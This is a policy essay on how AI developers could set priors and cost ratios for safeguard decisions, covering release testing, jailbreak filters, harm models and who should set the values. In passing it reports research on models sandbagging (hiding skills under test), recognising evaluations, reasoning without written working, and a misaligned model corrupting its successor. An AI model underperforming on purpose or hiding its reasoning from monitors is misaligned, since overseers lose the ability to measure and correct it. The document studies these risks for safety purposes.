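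Companies usually express these beliefs in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a scale of phrases, calling strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 0.1%, the cost ratios at which those beliefs would justify safeguards differ by a factor of more than 50. The threshold for a decision can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse are adequate.

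The rule also leaves out the cost of a false alarm, which varies greatly between these cases. A sabotage report takes staff time, a biology filter refuses some legitimate users, and holding back a model costs far more. Suppose a missed capability is 50 times as bad as a needless filter, and a needless delay is 25 times as bad. If the delay and the filter would prevent the same harm, the cost ratio for the delay is only 2, and its cut-off is 33%. A company that switches on a filter at 3% but refuses to delay a release at 10% may therefore be consistent, though outsiders can't check this unless the company states both costs.

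### How often a test would miss a capable model

Failure to draw out what a model can do (weak elicitation) is the most common cause of a miss. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or giving it several attempts and counting the best. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but leaving out repeated attempts can matter a great deal. An attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one success, and a model that succeeds at a task in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time.

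Attackers may also work harder than evaluators. Google gives this as a reason for conservative testing, and tries to test models with the software tools and computing power that real users are likely to give them. Anthropic used to require a margin for future improvement, so its tests were supposed to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power carried a model past a threshold. It dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure.

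Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to measure because a successful case looks like inability. In its risk report, Anthropic judges strong covert capabilities unlikely but lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated them. It says the same of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators could estimate a test's sensitivity to sandbagging by training models to hide a known skill and counting how many the test catches. The estimate would apply to natural sandbagging only if models without this training hid their skills in a similar way.

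The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. In December 2026 it reported that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without underperforming because of it, so the figure can't be converted into a miss rate.

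Anthropic's audits come a little closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A capability evaluator would need to know both, because a suspicious model might hide a skill, try harder or carry on as before. The 43% also shouldn't be used as q in the worked example, since the audits looked for bad behaviour and not for missing skills.

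Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch sandbagging, but it may become less reliable. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

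These findings give good reason to doubt an assumed sensitivity of 80%, but none of them supports 40% or any other particular number. A company can still calculate the break-even sensitivity, which is 66% in the example, and ask its evaluators whether they would defend a claim that the test's sensitivity is higher. They might if elicitation was thorough and the model has no apparent reason to hide the skill being tested. A careful evaluator would probably hesitate if the model usually suspects a test and can do much of its reasoning unseen.

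### Fixed rules and stated costs

One argument for a fixed precautionary rule is that expected-cost calculations are easy to manipulate. In the worked example, after a negative result and assuming the test works as designed, safeguards are necessary at a cost ratio of 90 but not at 80. A company with a launch date has a strong reason to choose 80, and nobody could prove it wrong. A rule such as "safeguards stay on unless outside reviewers agree that the ability is absent" is harder to manipulate, and outsiders can check whether the company has complied. The rule also protects against overconfidence about small probabilities, which evaluators can rarely check against events.

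Fixed rules have changed more in practice than this argument assumes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Since July, automated research hasn't crossed the threshold if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend may simply continue.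 That may be right, but without a stated cost ratio, readers can't tell whether a revision reflects a better understanding of the danger or a greater willingness to accept it.

Anthropic's main reason for the February change was competition. If one careful developer pauses while others release unprotected models, the world may end up less safe. In the decision rule, competition lowers the miss cost because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another company's model. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, a cost ratio of 50 falls to 5 and the cut-off rises from 2% to 17%. Google also considers the capabilities and protections of other public models.

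The arithmetic is sound for one company, but every company can use it, and each can cite the others' missing safeguards as a reason to omit its own. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to join the chief executive in approving the risk report when such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

A company can combine a firm rule with a stated cost. Before it has any results, it could publish a cost ratio, the cut-off that follows from it and the lowest test sensitivity it is prepared to assume, and commit to the resulting decision. NIST fixes its costs in advance for much the same reason. Publishing these numbers would let critics dispute each one separately, whereas under a bare "cannot rule out" rule they can only say that they would have decided differently. For example, they might accept the ratio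 of 50 but argue that nobody has shown a sensitivity above 66%.

### Running more tests first

A company can also put off the decision. Whether that is wise depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. Suppose the model will be in service for a year, the test with 80% sensitivity takes a month, and both kinds of cost build up evenly over the year. In the same units as before:

| Policy | Expected cost |
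|---|---|
| Safeguards on all year | 0.95 |
| Safeguards off for the first month, then follow the test | 0.75 |
| Safeguards on for the first month, then follow the test | 0.62 |

Switching safeguards on and testing afterwards is the best option here, because a month of needless safeguards has a lower cost than a month's risk of a miss. The calculation assumes that the company would remove the safeguards after a negative result. If it never removes them, its cost is 0.95 plus the cost of the test.

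More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. In the worked example, a second independent negative result would lower the probability from 1.2% to about 0.3%. If the same poor prompting or sandbagging produced both results, the probability would stay near 1.2%, or near 3.4% if the real sensitivity was 40%. Better elicitation may therefore be a better use of money than another set of similar questions. Testing can also carry risks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites an incident during the institute's testing as evidence that AI agents sometimes don't behave as intended.

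The case for releasing a model first and watching for misuse is strongest when mistakes are reversible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of models offered through a company's own servers is relatively low-stakes, since the company can withdraw a model and would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large. That seems reasonable for many kinds of cybercrime. The argument is weak when a thief has copied the model, because the company can't withdraw the copy. It is also weak for the worst harms that Anthropic considers under novel weapons, which could match or exceed COVID-19, because withdrawing the model wouldn't contain a pathogen that someone had already released.

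The most cautious form of deferral is to hold back the model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This prevents public misuse of those models while evaluators work, but the company's own staff can still use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, often long before release, when a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor. A company that waits for the finished model before deciding on safeguards has already gone months without protection against those risks.

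## How priors and costs could be set and justified

A company that wants to score a jailbreak filter by expected cost needs a prior and a cost ratio. It can copy them from an existing evaluation, estimate them from traffic and harm models, ask people, or infer them from earlier decisions. None of these methods gives good values for both numbers, so the company would probably have to combine several and show how much the result depends on each.

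### Copying an existing setting

Copying is the easiest method. The β of 1.9 in ASVspoof 5 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fakes and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. If a company keeps that β in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, it implicitly treats a miss as about 5,300 times as bad as a needless refusal:

| Share of harmful requests | Cost ratio that gives a β of 1.9 |
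|---|---|
| 8% | 6 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 530 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,300 |
| 1 in a million | 530,000 |

The prior also affects whether a detector is worth running. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for each true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, it would raise about 250. Running it therefore makes sense only if a miss is worse than 12 false alerts at the 2% rate, or about 250 at the 0.1% rate.

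Some benchmarks borrow a prior from another setting. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors meant to predict a model's harmful behaviour, uses 8%, a figure for the share of malicious queries in public chat logs, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct at that prior. A monitor that just met both limits would flag 2.8% of benign cases. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, only 0.3% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

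Other researchers set the costs indirectly, through a standard rule for choosing thresholds. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) picks the "optimal" threshold for its classifiers by maximising recall minus the false-alarm rate. This sets β to 1, so with one harmful request in 10,000, a miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. The paper also offers a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which corresponds to a β of zero because avoiding false alarms, however many, could never justify a single miss.

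*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters that keep planted documents out of a language model's search results, is more open about the choice. It calls the cost ratio a "governance input" and tries values of 1, 5, 10 and 20. Those values suit settings where attacks are common. If only one item in 10,000 is an attack, even a ratio of 20 gives a β of 500. At that β, a filter that blocks 0.2% of benign items is no better than no filter, even if it catches every attack.

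### Counting harmful requests in a sample

An operator can estimate the prior by labelling a sample of its own traffic. Pinterest has done this daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

A plain random sample would contain few violations. The system therefore samples items with many views or high risk scores more often, and weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection to correct for this. An item 50 times as likely to be sampled counts a fiftieth as much. Poor risk scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. A language model labels the items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and experts regularly check its labels.

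The labels contain errors, which the operator can correct with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly calls violations. Suppose 0.1% of requests are violations, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The labeller will flag 0.19% of requests, nearly twice the true share, and anyone who uses that figure as the prior will get about half the correct β. The formula recovers 0.1% if the operator knows r and f exactly. By the rule of 30, measuring f to within 30% takes about 30,000 acceptable requests with reliable labels. Even then, the corrected prior could be anywhere from 0.067% to 0.133%.

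The correction fails if the labeller can't detect the problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in one batch of conversations with transaction agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured share is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number.

Uncorrected flag counts can be wrong by far more than a factor of two. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran a word list over chat logs and audited the results. Only 1.3% of the flags in the hate category were correct, so a prior based on them would count about 77 flags for every correct one. Repetition also complicates the count, since the 6,403 turns flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts. An operator has to decide whether pasting the same template 50 times counts as 50 attempts or one.

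Sampling works for ordinary policy breaches but not for attempts at mass murder. If one request in a million were such an attempt, an operator would need to sample 30 million requests at random to expect 30 examples. Risk-weighted sampling reduces that number only if the attempts get high risk scores, which attackers try to avoid.

Finding nothing in a smaller sample also proves little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful results should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than half if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of traffic. For the rarest harms, the prior has to come from past attacks, police and intelligence work, or expert judgement, and it will be very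 uncertain.

### Building the cost of a miss from a harm model

A harm model breaks the cost of misuse into parts that someone can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose specific scenarios.
2. Split each one into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage from a success.
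3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose evidence of AI's abilities, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how that evidence should change each part of the model.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times over to get a distribution for the total.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences across attack types. Starting from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion.

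That figure is much less certain than it looks. The 90% interval for the starting point runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other main inputs are the researchers' illustrative values. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, which AI also helps defend against. If AI-assisted defence cancelled three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues strongly claim only that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm. They propose triggering safeguards the first time a model completes a simulated 32-step network attack under fixed test conditions, a trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

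An annual total also has to be divided by the number of missed requests to give the cost of a miss. If attackers needed 100 million answers from the model to do $67.9 billion of damage, each missed request would cost $679 on average. If they needed a billion, it would cost about $68.

Governments already put a price on deaths, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, one statistical life is worth $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion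 in damage. Fifty deaths come to $710 million at the department's value, so the two limits are of similar size.

Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and one missed request in 100,000 leads to such an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, each miss has an expected cost of 1,000 × $14.2 million / 100,000, or $142,000. If a needless refusal costs $5, the cost ratio is 28,400. If only one missed request in 10 million leads to an attack, the ratio falls to 284. This probability matters far more than whether a life is valued at $10 million or $15 million.

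In biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to produce a number. Most tests cover the early stages of making a weapon, where the main barrier is information. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with turning an agent into a weapon and releasing it, which could matter most. The value of a statistical life is also a weaker guide here, because it is based on small risks to individuals. A society might pay more to prevent 10,000 deaths in one attack than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents.

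### What a refusal costs

The other half of the ratio has received much less study. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) looked at refusals in which the system couldn't give a reliable answer, rather than safety blocks. Its results suggest that users may prefer a less reliable answer to a refusal. However, dissatisfaction with single refusals generally didn't lower people's ratings of the whole system. The paper warns against relaxing a refusal policy just because users dislike it.

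Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor way to price refusals. A better study would give people the same tasks with and without wrongful refusals, then measure the extra time they spent and the tasks they abandoned. If a refusal wastes ten minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour, it costs $5, the figure used above.

The average would still hide some large losses, because refusals can also do rare but serious harm. A filter that repeatedly blocks a vaccine researcher, for example, could delay work that saves lives. Flags that don't block anything can also do harm. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and a false alarm may mean that a stranger reads a private conversation.

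### Asking experts or the public

In decision curve analysis, a method for evaluating medical predictions, a researcher derives the cost ratio by asking how likely a disease must be before a doctor would act on it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* discusses thresholds from 5% to 20% for a lymph node biopsy. A doctor with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless biopsies for each useful one, and a doctor with a 20% threshold accepts up to four. The researcher then plots each model's net benefit over the whole range of thresholds.

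A panel of weapons experts, scientists and ordinary users could do the same for a filter. Someone who would stop a request with a 1% chance of being harmful has a cost ratio of 99. The panel should also ask for the answer as a count, because people often reason differently about percentages and counts. If the same person would accept only 20 needless refusals to stop one harmful request, the two answers conflict, and the panel needs to find out which one the person means.

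Public surveys can show what a wider group would accept. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people whether they would remove social media posts on topics such as election denial and vaccines, and whether they would punish the accounts. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies several features of each case to measure how much each one affects the choice. Adding the number of innocent posts also removed as another feature would let researchers estimate a cost ratio.

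The main weakness of surveys is that people disagree for reasons that more information won't remove. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people in ten countries were shown a standardised hateful post, their political ideology and attitudes to free speech predicted what they wanted done about it. An average of their answers would therefore depend on who was in the sample. I also expect surveys to work badly for catastrophic misuse, since few people have firm views about a one-in-a-million chance.

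### Inferring costs from past choices

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say. Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from labour, housing and product markets, for example from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. A company's choice of filter or threshold can similarly be used to estimate the costs it assigns to classifier errors.

Inferring a cost ratio from a company's past choices requires choices between options that differ only in their misses and refusals. Anthropic's published choices don't meet that condition, because savings on compute could explain them. Past choices may also have been careless or selfish, so they can show what ratio a company has used but not what ratio it should use.

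### Three kinds of request and two filters

The a-DCF's separate priors and costs can also keep mild misuse apart from severe misuse. For a filter, the three classes could be benign requests, ordinary policy breaches and rare attempts at catastrophic misuse:

cost = C_fa × π_benign × P_fa + C_breach × π_breach × P_breach + C_cat × π_cat × P_cat

P_fa is the share of benign requests that the filter stops. P_breach and P_cat are the shares of breaches and catastrophic requests, respectively, that it misses.

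Suppose a million requests include 10,000 ordinary breaches and 10 catastrophic attempts. A needless refusal costs 1, a missed breach costs 10 and a missed catastrophic request costs 10,000. Two imaginary filters, C and D, have these results:

| | Filter C, error rate | Filter D, error rate | Filter C, cost | Filter D, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests stopped | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1,980 | 4,950 |
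| Ordinary breaches missed | 10% | 20% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Catastrophic requests missed | 30% | 10% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | 41,980 | 34,950 |

A classifier that never flagged anything would have a cost of 200,000, so the normalised costs are 0.21 for C and 0.17 for D. Catastrophic requests are 0.001% of the traffic but account for 71% of C's cost. Ordinary breaches account for the largest share of D's cost.

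A two-class evaluation would wrongly favor C over D. Ordinary breaches outnumber catastrophic requests 1,000 to 1, so the pooled miss rates are 10% for C and 20% for D. C also stops fewer benign requests, so it would score better on both errors and therefore at any cost ratio.

The three-class ranking depends heavily on the catastrophic term, as the cheapest choice at other values shows:

| Cost of missing a catastrophic request | 10 attempts per million | 1 attempt per million |
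|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Filter C | Filter C |
| 10,000 | Filter D | Filter C |
| 100,000 | Filter D | Filter D |
| 1,000,000 | Block everything | Filter D |

Only the product of the two uncertain numbers matters. D is better than C when the number of attempts per million, multiplied by the cost of missing one, is above about 65,000. The product in the main example is 100,000, so halving either number would reverse the ranking.

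The comparison also depends on the miss rates. If D actually missed 25% of catastrophic requests, the product would have to exceed about 260,000 for D to be the better choice, and C would score better in the main example. Evaluators can distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 25% one with about 100 independent attacks, but they cannot find out how many terrorists use the filter by testing it. The most useful result to publish is therefore the break-even product, because readers can then judge whether the product is more likely to be above or below 65,000 without settling on an exact value.

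### Harms that cannot be compared

Some people will object to putting a refused homework question and mass murder on the same scale. A milder version of this problem arises in medicine. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill, while a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently.

Anyone who chooses a threshold makes this trade-off, even without stating it. Leaving it unstated can also distort the decision. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by cutting two air pollutants because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The costs to power plants are still given in dollars, and it is easy to treat a benefit without a dollar value as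 zero.

A more promising alternative is to keep the harms separate and limit one of them, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does for missed attacks. An operator could require a filter to miss at most 15% of catastrophic requests, then choose the filter with the lowest remaining costs among those that meet the limit. This rules out C without anyone having to assign a cost to a massacre. With a limit of 35%, both filters pass, and the operator would choose C because its remaining costs are lower. Someone still has to justify the 15% limit, but people may find that easier than justifying a cost.

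### Catastrophes that outweigh everything else

If the worst outcome is bad enough, its term outweighs the others and the formula always favors more caution. This already happens in the three-class example at a cost of 1,000,000, where blocking everything scores better than either filter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows the same effect for society as a whole. Even at the low probabilities of disaster it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, its ideal planner would spend at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk.

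It helps to base the cost of a miss on the expected harm from one missed request rather than on the harm of a catastrophe. Most missed requests lead to no harm, because the attacker still needs materials, skill and luck. A harm model includes those steps, but their probabilities remain uncertain.

In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) studies systems that hand over tasks they can't safely do, and suggests two further remedies. The expected loss is the frequency of fatal cases multiplied by the detector's miss rate and the size of the loss. If the loss becomes ten times as large, the miss rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same. Otherwise, the operator has to cap the loss by other means. For biological weapons, screening orders for synthetic DNA might partly do this. Qian avoids relying on the frequency, since history is a bad guide to rare disasters, and concentrates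 on the miss rate, which developers can test. But the number of labelled fatal examples needed for testing grows in proportion to the loss.

There is also a legal argument for dropping the calculation when nobody can estimate the probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whom critics of precaution often cite, accepts "a large margin of safety" in such cases, provided that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve it. That supports setting a firm limit on catastrophic misses and using expected cost to decide everything else.

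### Harm that would have happened anyway

The cost of a miss should include only the harm the filter could have prevented. If an attacker would succeed 8% of the time without the model's answer and 10% with it, the cost of the miss is 2% of the harm from a successful attack, not 10%.

It is hard to agree on a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. In the versions Anterola and colleagues compared, Google's cyber threshold measured added harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds named no baseline. A company that compares its model with its competitors' latest releases will get a lower miss cost than one that compares it with a search engine. Fixing the baseline to a specific date would stop the miss cost from falling each time another company released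 an unprotected model.

### Costs that fall on different people

Users bear the cost of needless refusals, while most victims of misuse have never used the model, so a developer's own interests are a bad guide to the right cost ratio. With the earlier costs of $142,000 for a miss and $5 for a needless refusal, the ratio for society is 28,400. If the developer bears 1% of the cost of a miss through lawsuits and lost reputation, and half the cost of a refusal through lost customers, its private ratio is 568.

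Adding up everyone's costs fixes that error but raises the question of whether some people's losses should count for more. Valuing the time lost to refusals by wages would make a lawyer's time count for more than a student's. US agencies have mostly avoided such distinctions when valuing lives. The Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from this practice in 2024, when it adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's in sensitivity analyses, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Equal values per person are a reasonable default for filters too.

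### Developers who choose flattering numbers

Another reason the commission gave was that doubling the value made it look as if the agency was inflating benefits to justify the rules it wanted. The same concern applies directly to AI companies, because the supplier of filter C is tempted to assume that catastrophic attempts are very rare, and the supplier of filter D is tempted to assume the opposite.

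Fixing the priors and costs before testing helps, but a supplier that already knows its product's strengths can still choose values that favor it. Publishing the error rate for each class is a stronger protection, because anyone can then recalculate the result with other priors and costs. If the supplier publishes only a final score, a critic can't tell whether a good result comes from the classifier or from the chosen values.

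Companies have even more freedom when they don't state these values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 0% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. The company's framework mentioned thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probabilities for specific risks.

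### Who should set the values

Developers, standards bodies and regulators each have something that the others lack:

| Who sets the values | Advantage | Weakness | What it would have to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees the traffic and can test the filter | Gains from flattering values | Error rates for each class, the audited prior and how it took the sample, the costs, and the date it fixed them |
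| Standards body | Can give all developers the same definitions | Has no traffic of its own and may depend on industry experts | Definitions of each class, the unit of decision, the baseline for added harm, and reasons for each value |
| Regulator | Can count harm to outsiders and demand data | Moves slowly, and its values may change with the government | The harm model, the value per death, replies to objections, and results at other plausible values |

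Developers currently publish much less than this. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists its detection methods and explains how users can appeal. Its *Trust & transparency* gives counts, such as 126,597 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, and links to the company's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Neither page gives error rates, priors or costs. Readers can't calculate a prior from the number of reports without also knowing the total traffic and the number of cases missed.

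Leaving the values to each developer also produces inconsistent decisions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 in a first evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High risk and added safeguards under its framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it.

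A standards body could remove much of this inconsistency without putting a value on a human life. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. Filters would need agreement on what counts as a catastrophic request, whether to count requests or conversations, and how to audit the labels. Developers could then measure their own priors and error rates by a common method.

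A regulator is better placed than the developer to set the cost of catastrophic misses, since the people at risk have no contract with the developer. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because it penalises a company for breaking its own framework rather than for failing to meet a common minimum. A regulator could set that minimum and leave the cost of milder breaches to the developer, whose customers can at least go elsewhere if the filter refuses too much.
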